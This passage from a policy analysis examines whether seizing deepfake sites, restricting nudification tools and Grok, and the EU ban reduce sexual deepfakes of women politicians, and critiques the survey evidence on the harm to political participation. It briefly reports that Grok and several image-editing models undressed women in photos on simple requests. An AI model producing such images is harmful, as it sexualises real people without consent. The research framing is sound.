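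The next large seizure was on 14 September, when the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized 12 domains that sold or displayed sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Agora mentions eight of them, probably because the other four were not on its list.

Shultz credits the seizure with ending the exposure of 19 national legislators, about 13% of the 147 in the July audit. That is a substantial result from one operation, which began with a single complaint, according to Lane (2026) in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*. But that figure comes from matching the July results against the seized domains, not from a new search for those legislators. If someone copied the images to another site in late September, the legislators would be exposed again and the figure would still be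 19.

A seizure takes away a site's address, but the operator may still have the files and be free to start again. Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the Manhattan seizure, and District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many more sites remained. His office promised to watch for the same sites under new domains. CFAKE may be harder to revive because French police also arrested someone.

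The closure of 4chan's request board in May 2026 was potentially the most informative, because users went there to have new images made. Shultz cites Open Measures, a social media analysis company, which found that daily activity on the board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. That increase came before the closure, so it can't show what the closure did. It could equally reflect a move from MrDeepFakes to 4chan or general growth. There appears to be no public count of where the requests went after May.

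### Closing the tools

San Francisco's city attorney has sued nudification sites. By June 2025, ten of them were offline and one company had accepted a $100,000 penalty and a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the office's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Later that year, Indicator saw some progress against the spread of finished images but judged the nudifiers "as entrenched as ever", and in March 2026 ISD found 181 nudification sites.

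ISD's research helps explain why closing a few sites has so little effect. Among 28 sites it examined closely, it found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator. Some operators ran several sites for different kinds of customers, which also left them with others if they lost one. They built the sites with standard software they can quickly set up again at a new address. About 80% of the 181 domains hid their owner's name in the public register.

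An authority that removes one address at a time will therefore often leave the same business running at another. It would do better to identify the operator and act against all of its sites on the same day. ISD's findings also give some support to Agora's proposals for infrastructure companies, because two companies deliver the pages of about three quarters of the 181 sites. But if only one of them refused to serve these sites, the operators could move to a competitor.

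The available visitor figures conflict, which makes it hard to tell whether pressure on the tools is working. Indicator's counts for October 2025 and October 2026 suggest rapid growth, to 38 million visits a month at the ten leading sites. But ISD counted 161 million visits to its top ten between December 2025 and February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Compared with that figure, Indicator's October 2026 count would be a fall of almost 30%. The figures probably conflict because ISD also included face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards. Measuring a trend would require using the same definition for each count.

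The best evidence that restrictions reduce casual use comes from X. ISD found more than 428,000 posts from between November 2025 and the end of March 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. About 380,000 were from before February, most from the two weeks around New Year. After X restricted Grok's public account, the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Many people evidently stopped asking once the request no longer worked.

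Part of this fall would probably have happened anyway, as the trend passed and newspapers lost interest. Some users may have switched to Grok's separate app or to a nudification site, where ISD could not see their requests. Still, strangers could no longer easily humiliate a woman in the replies to her own photograph, and private tools do not bring back that form of abuse.

In March 2026 ISD easily found nudification apps on both Google Play and Apple's App Store, but by June the same search terms no longer returned them. This makes the apps harder to find by accident. It is unknown whether their users went to websites instead.

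### Models on personal computers

Closing a site or tool cannot remove a model that someone has already downloaded. Shultz argues that the makers of sexual deepfakes have "moved into the shadows" since the large public sites closed, often using tools on their own machines. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users were learning to make images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grew. ISD found that the links in the Telegram channels it studied led mostly to open-source AI tools and technology news rather than to commercial nudifiers.

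ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models, each adapted to reproduce a real person's likeness. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, one model-sharing platform banned such models under pressure from payment companies, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the leading platform for open AI models. The same files moved from one company to another, which shows that pressure on payment firms, which Agora recommends, can change one platform's rules without reducing the supply of these models.

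But a downloaded model is not necessarily used at home. Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small apps that anyone can try in a browser. AI Forensics used an AI-generated picture of a person to test nine models behind prominent image-editing apps, and seven undressed the person on a simple request (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). The team also reviewed the code of popular Spaces and found that only 3% checked the finished images and none checked what users asked for.

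To find out what people wanted from such apps, AI Forensics published several of its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error. It did not advertise them as nudifiers. In one week they received 1,081 different requests, and an AI model classified 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% concerned a child. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, so politicians were at most a small part of the demand. The share of sexual requests may be somewhat too high, because users who got an error could reword a request and have it counted twice.

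These users relied on a company's servers instead of moving to their own computers. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe this as typical, because it requires no technical skill. Much of the research that Shultz cites as evidence that the abuse moves out of sight also concerns such services. Some deepfake makers have surely moved to home computers, but nobody has shown that most have.

This is fairly encouraging for a ban aimed at providers. Hosted tools can be shut off, and they serve the people with the least skill and patience, who are the most likely to give up. Hugging Face already forbids sexual content made without consent, so it would only have to enforce its own policy. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, and ran it on the platform. A host with a similar check could find these apps without waiting for complaints.

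The ban will probably do much less to stop committed makers. In *Abusing Athletes*, López G. reports Graphika's finding that groups that make sexual deepfakes keep adapting to tighter limits on mainstream models. If most people who make fakes of politicians are hobbyists like these, the ban may protect schoolgirls and office workers better than MEPs. This is a guess, because no study has established who makes the fakes of MEPs.

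### Countries with longer enforcement

In Britain, sites have ignored rules that authorities do not apply. Since July 2025, Britain has required websites with pornography to check that visitors are adults. On 1 April 2026, ISD found that 163 of the 181 sites it studied appeared to be accessible from the UK. Only two of those checked visitors' ages, while 61 asked them to click a button and 100 did nothing. Less than two months earlier, Britain had also made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake. ISD's figures can't show whether enforcement would move users elsewhere, because almost nothing had been closed.

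Australia has had a deepfake law since 2024, and South Korea has trained police officers to recognise sexual deepfakes. Neither country appears to have published figures that show whether abuse has fallen or moved to other sites. Numbers of arrests, complaints and takedowns are not enough to show this, because they can rise when enforcement improves as well as when abuse increases.

### Images online, images made and people targeted

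Much of the disagreement about closures comes from treating three outcomes as one: the number of fakes that others can find online, the number made (including those kept on someone's phone), and the number of people targeted, however many fakes show each one.

These numbers can move in opposite directions. Suppose a seizure removes 10,000 pictures of 100 actresses, and in the same month 5,000 men each make one fake of a different woman they know and keep it on a private device. A search of public websites would find 10,000 fewer images, which would look like a great success, but it would miss the 5,000 new images and the 5,000 women newly targeted.

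| Event | What researchers measured afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes closes, May 2025 | More posts and requests on other forums | Images online; demand for new ones |
| Limits on Grok's public account, January 2026 | Fewer requests on X | Images made, on one service |
| 4chan's request board closes, May 2026 | Nothing public | None |
| CFAKE seizure, June 2026 | Google listings that remained | None directly |
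| Manhattan seizure, September 2026 | 19 legislators no longer exposed on the seized domains | People targeted, on a fixed list |

Closing a gallery can be worthwhile even if it does not stop the contributors. If they move to a smaller site, fewer people will usually see what they post.

### A study that could settle it

The EU ban is a good opportunity to test this, because Agora ran both of its searches before the ban began to apply. It could repeat them a year later with the same domains, the same coding rules and only the legislators still in office.

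A fixed list of domains is necessary, but on its own it would make enforcement look better than it is, because sites on the list can close while their replacements go uncounted. Agora would therefore also need a second list, drawn up afresh each time by the same written procedure. If exposure fell only on the old list, that would mean the abuse had moved, while a fall on both would mean public exposure had declined. Including legislators from outside the EU would help separate the effect of the ban from worldwide trends, though imperfectly, since closing a site can protect women everywhere.

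The national audit is large enough to detect a halving in cases, but the MEP study is not. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as a fall from 38 national legislators with live depictions to 19 about 2% of the time, and one as large as a fall from eight MEPs to four about 39% of the time. Both figures assume that the cases are independent. Several may depend on one site, which would make chance swings larger, so more than one repeat would be wise.

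To estimate how many sexual deepfakes stay private, researchers would need to survey people anonymously before and after enforcement, asking whether they have made one and with what kind of tool. Many would lie, but if about the same share lied each time, researchers could still detect a change. For the EU ban, they would have to run the first survey soon, before authorities start closing sites.

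## What sexual deepfakes do to women in politics

The harm sexual deepfakes do should partly determine how much effort governments put into closing sites, prosecuting offenders or enforcing the ban. Politicians who have spoken about fakes of themselves describe disgust and humiliation, and there is little reason to doubt them. Campaigners often also claim that the abuse pushes women out of politics and so damages democracy. That may be true, but most of the figures they cite come from surveys about online abuse in general.

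### What affected politicians have said

Lena Schilling told The Guardian that she felt sick when she saw the fake nudes of herself. They were made from photographs of an early press conference, and she remembered how nervous she had been and how carefully she had prepared. She found it very hard to accept that someone had used such a picture to hurt and humiliate her, according to nra.lv's *Mūs izģērba bez mūsu piekrišanas* (2026), a Latvian account of the interview. She said politics was already hard enough to enter, and asked what would happen to society if more and more women disappeared from public life.

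The Latvian article counts Schilling among the 50 MEPs in Agora's study, but the study names nobody. Her party had announced on 28 September, while Agora was still searching for MEPs' names, that she was affected (APA-OTS, *Schilling/Reintke/Grüne zu neuer Deepfake Studie*, 2026). She has not withdrawn from politics, and within two months of that announcement she had helped organise both of the MEPs' letters on enforcement.

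Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, responded differently when several suggestive fakes of her circulated. On 5 May 2026 she republished one, which was not a nude and so falls outside the strict definition of a sexual deepfake. She joked that whoever made it had "made me look a lot better", CP24 (2026) reported, and added, "I can defend myself. Many others cannot." She blamed a "zealous opponent" for passing the pictures off as real, according to EBU Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes*.

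The post that Meloni republished included a comment that she should be "ashamed" of herself, Newsday (2026) reported, and Women's Agenda found that many other commenters also believed the picture was real. Meloni had previously filed a defamation suit over pornographic deepfakes, according to the news site Statement.

Meloni complained mainly about deception and advised people to check a picture before believing or sharing it. That advice would not have helped Schilling, who was hurt by what someone had done with her photograph, whether or not anyone thought the image was real. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that the central harm lies in making and circulating the images without consent, and that a growing body of research supports this view.

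Public testimony probably gives an incomplete picture of how women react. A politician needs some confidence, and usually her party's support, to tell a newspaper about fake nudes of herself. The women who suffered most may say nothing, and others may no longer think abuse is worth mentioning. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* quotes a member of parliament who told researchers in 2016, years before nudifiers were common: "It is the norm."

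### What the surveys measured

Surveys include women who would never speak to a newspaper. Shultz and colleagues rely on a survey by HateAid, a Berlin organisation that counsels victims of online hate, and the Technical University of Munich (TUM), published as *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* (HateAid, 2025). Posetti, Williams and colleagues studied women in other public roles in *Tipping point* (2026), written for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. The "cyberviolence survey" in the European Parliament's *International Women Day* press kit asked ordinary citizens for their views as part of Eurobarometer, the EU's series of public opinion polls.

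| Survey | Who answered | Main subject | Results on deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateAid and TUM, April to October 2024 | 1,114 politically active people in Germany | Online abuse of every kind | Fear of fake nudes or leaked intimate pictures |
| Posetti and colleagues, late 2025 | 641 women journalists, human rights defenders and activists in 119 countries | Online violence of every kind | Share of women targeted with deepfakes or other manipulated images |
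| Eurobarometer, February 2024 | EU citizens | Attitudes to women who face abuse | None |

Shultz and colleagues cite HateAid's best-known result, that 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. Among men who had experienced digital violence, the figure was 10%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. HateAid's German wording is that the women had "already thought" of leaving, which could mean anything from a passing thought to a serious plan.

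The 22% applies only to the 362 women, out of 571 surveyed, who had experienced digital violence. That is about 80 women, or 14% of all the women surveyed. The English synopsis, HateAid's *Under attack & abandoned* (2025), gives the 22% simply for "women", so the distinction is easy to miss. "Women in politics" is also a loose description, because only two thirds of all respondents were politicians. The others included activists, academics, journalists and influencers. Based on the published shares, about 215 of the 571 women, or nearly two in five, were not politicians.

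HateAid says the results are not representative. The researchers contacted people by email, by telephone and at party events, and anyone who wished could take part. The 22% could be too high, because people with bad experiences may have been keener to answer, or too low, because women who had left politics because of abuse were harder to reach.

The larger problem is that HateAid defines "digital violence" broadly, from insults and threats to stalking, unsolicited genital pictures and sexual deepfakes. Of the women affected, 89% had received abusive comments about their political positions, and almost a quarter had received threats of sexual violence. The 22% figure doesn't show how many were thinking of a fake image. The most relevant result is that 25% of affected women and 13% of affected men feared that someone would publish fake nudes or real intimate pictures of them. This measures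 only fear, and it predates the Grok episode by more than a year.

Posetti and colleagues asked women about deepfakes, but the women were not politicians. *'Virtual rape'*, Davies's Euronews article on the findings, reports that 6% of the 641 respondents, or about 38 women, had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images, which were not necessarily sexual. More than 40% of all respondents had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% had held back from speaking out professionally. Even if everyone in the 6% had censored herself, most of the women who did so had not been targeted in this way. Some of them may have feared it, but the headline's claim that "AI and deepfakes are silencing women" is much stronger than these numbers support.

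The figures on mental health have the same limitation. According to Davies, one in four respondents reported anxiety or depression, and 13% had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. But these figures concern online violence in general, and some journalists and human rights defenders also face war, prison or attacks in the street. UN Women distributed the questionnaire with partner organisations, according to iKNOW Politics' *Tipping Point* (2026), so here too the women with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to respond. UN Women's *When justice fails* refers to research in which more than half of American deepfake victims had contemplated suicide. That figure is about deepfakes but not about politicians, who usually have support from staff and a party.

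According to Davies, women reported 25% of cases to the police, but "only 15% of police" took legal action. It is unclear whether this means 15% of the reported cases or 15% of all cases. About a quarter of those who went to the police felt that officers blamed them, for example by asking what they had done to provoke the abuse. The same share said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves. In HateAid's survey, 30% of the people affected had filed a criminal complaint, and many did not know whom to accuse because the attackers used pseudonyms.

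Both surveys also link online abuse to abuse offline. In a UN Women survey, 41% of women in public life who had experienced digital violence reported offline attacks or harassment linked to it, according to UN News (2026). HateAid found that 71% of people who had experienced digital violence had also experienced some form of violence offline, compared with 47% of those who had not. Part of that gap must be due to visibility, since well-known politicians attract more abuse of both kinds. Still, a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online has good reason to wonder whether its maker will also harass or attack her offline.

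### Thinking about leaving and actually leaving

Sources differ in how firmly they state the effect on democracy. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann write that "the evidence is clear" and that such content has a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation. The European Parliamentary Research Service writes more cautiously that these pressures "can hamper" participation. HateAid also uses the term "silencing effect" to describe people holding back because of online hate. It cites a representative German study from 2024, in which more than half of internet users said that such hate made them less willing to state their political opinions or join discussions. That study covered ordinary internet users and hateful comments, so it is not direct evidence of how sexual deepfakes affect women in politics.

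Politicians who face hostility of any kind often think about quitting. HateAid's review of earlier research cites a 2024 survey of volunteer mayors in Germany by the polling company forsa. Of the mayors who had been insulted, threatened or attacked, 28% had seriously considered leaving politics because they feared for their own or their families' safety. The question was not about deepfakes, but the share was higher than the 22% among women in HateAid's own survey.

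Self-reported changes in behaviour are better evidence than thoughts. In a TUM survey of MEPs, 17% of women who had received threats said they had posted less on social media afterwards, compared with 6% of men. Among the women, 14% said they had cut back on public events. Agora studied the same parliament, but these results concern threats rather than fake images. Voters hear less from an MEP who posts less, though she can still vote and negotiate.

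In a survey of party members, many young women also said they thought longer before posting or avoided political statements, according to the University of Basel's *Online abuse pushes women out of politics*. Daniel Höhmann, one of the researchers, calls their withdrawal "a serious democratic deficit".

Some prominent women have left their political roles. DW's *Hate, threats force more and more women out of public life* (2025) reports that Anna-Karin Hatt resigned as leader of Sweden's Centre Party in October 2025 after five months, and that Sigrid Kaag, a former Dutch deputy prime minister, withdrew from national politics after repeated threats of violence against her and her family. These cases show that hostility can end a political career, but neither concerns sexual deepfakes. In HateAid's interviews, a German federal politician said she was going to resign and give up party politics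 because she no longer wanted to be in the public eye in this way. The interviews were anonymous, so readers cannot check whether she did.

Departures are also hard to attribute to a single cause. In another survey that HateAid cites, 28% of German mayors and district heads did not want to stand again at the next local election. They mentioned hostility, but also age, workload and a lack of appreciation.

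Researchers could test this directly at the next European election, in 2029, by comparing how many women with and without live depictions stand again. But Shultz and colleagues found only eight women MEPs in live depictions. Suppose that three quarters of women MEPs normally stand again, so six of the eight would be expected to. If only four did, that would look like a large effect, but chance alone would produce a result of four or fewer about 11% of the time. The comparison would also have to allow for fame, since well-known women are more exposed to deepfakes and may have more reason to stay.

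Surveys of sitting politicians miss the women who never stand for office. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told The Parliament Magazine in 2024 that "more women and girls are going to be reluctant to go into politics". Deterring women from standing may be the most important effect of sexual deepfakes, and it is the hardest to observe. HateAid included activists and academics in its survey for this reason. Three quarters of the respondents who were not politicians had thought about taking on more political responsibility. It would be much better to follow such people for several years, recording who becomes a candidate and who has encountered or feared sexual deepfakes, than to ask sitting politicians whether they have thought of leaving.

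### How voters might react

Sexual deepfakes could also harm democracy by changing how voters judge women in politics. Dawn (2025) reports that researchers worry the images endanger women's careers and undermine public trust. Shultz wrote in September 2026 that no one had yet assessed the direct impact on democracy.

In the Eurobarometer poll, 43% of respondents across the EU agreed that women who share intimate pictures with someone are "at least partially responsible if the image is shared online without their consent", while 53% disagreed. More people agreed than disagreed in 13 member states, and agreement was highest in Latvia, at 74%. The question was about real pictures, and a deepfake victim has shared nothing. But a voter who mistakes a fake for a leaked photograph may well blame the woman for it, as the commenter blamed Meloni, and that might lose her votes.

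In the same survey, 83% of women aged 18 to 24 disagreed that women who share opinions on social media should accept sexist or abusive replies, compared with 66% of men that age. If these attitudes affect how people vote, a fake could do more damage with some groups of voters than with others.

An experiment could test whether sexual deepfakes change how voters judge a woman candidate, without using any image. Researchers would invent a candidate and give randomly chosen groups of voters different written reports about her. One group would read only about her policies. Another would also read that a fake nude of her was circulating, and a third that a nude was circulating and she said it was fake. The voters would then rate her competence and say whether they would vote for her. Using a male candidate as well would show whether voters treat women differently. The deepfake could reduce her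 support or increase it, since some voters may sympathise with a victim. One short report also could not reproduce what months of abuse might do to a real campaign.

Some researchers also worry about blackmail. The Fulcrum describes the risk that someone could use such images to force political concessions from lawmakers. A fake can work even if it would fool nobody, because the politician may want to avoid the humiliation. Agora could not measure this danger by searching public websites, because a blackmailer threatens to publish an image and loses most of his power once it is public.

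### When nobody finds an image

Most of the 50 MEPs in Agora's study had no live depiction, so it matters whether a gateway page or a leftover search result harms a woman. Shultz and colleagues believe both should be counted. In the September audit, Shultz argues that the only "act" required of a victim is to hold office. A woman on a gateway page cannot know how many visitors have used the link or what they did with the results, and more visitors can use it as long as the page stays up.

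HateAid's results give this argument some support. A quarter of the women affected by digital violence fear that fake nudes or intimate pictures of them could appear, so the threat can be a burden before any image exists. McGlynn similarly describes women in politics who "constantly second-guess" what they see online. A leftover search result can add to that burden, because the woman it names may not be able to prove that no such image ever existed.

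Shultz and colleagues also write that the aim of the abuse is "to humiliate, silence and push them out of public roles". That is plausible when someone posts a fake of a politician he hates. But the operator of a gateway site may just want customers, and operators who misuse politicians' names to attract searches may want only traffic. A woman can suffer the same distress whatever the motive, but a page built for profit is weak evidence of a campaign to drive women from office.

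These cases are worth counting separately mainly because they differ so much in severity. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP who says she has not been a victim herself, told The Parliament Magazine that a nude picture of a woman circulating anywhere is "the definition of serious harm", and that the woman should not have to prove it. Many people would agree with her about a depiction that is still online, but far fewer would agree about a dead link to a page that may never have held a picture. A total that includes both makes it easier for sceptics to dismiss the serious cases along with the doubtful ones.

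An MEP also has to know about a gateway page before it can distress her or lead her to resign. Someone who secretly makes a fake nude of her still wrongs her, and the law may reasonably punish him, but a survey of her wellbeing would not detect that wrong. Combining the categories therefore makes the effect on democracy harder to study, because the count may include both women who gave up public events and women who did not know that anything had happened.

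Using the largest number carries a further risk. If fear of abuse keeps women from standing for office, a headline that one in six women MEPs is "affected by deepfake pornography" may itself discourage a few of them. Researchers should still report a real danger, but this risk is a good reason to say how many women had an image online and how many had only a search record.

The distinction also matters to the MEPs, because a woman who learns only that she is one of the 50 doesn't know whether to call the police about an image, complain to a data protection authority about a gateway page, or ask Google to remove a dead link.
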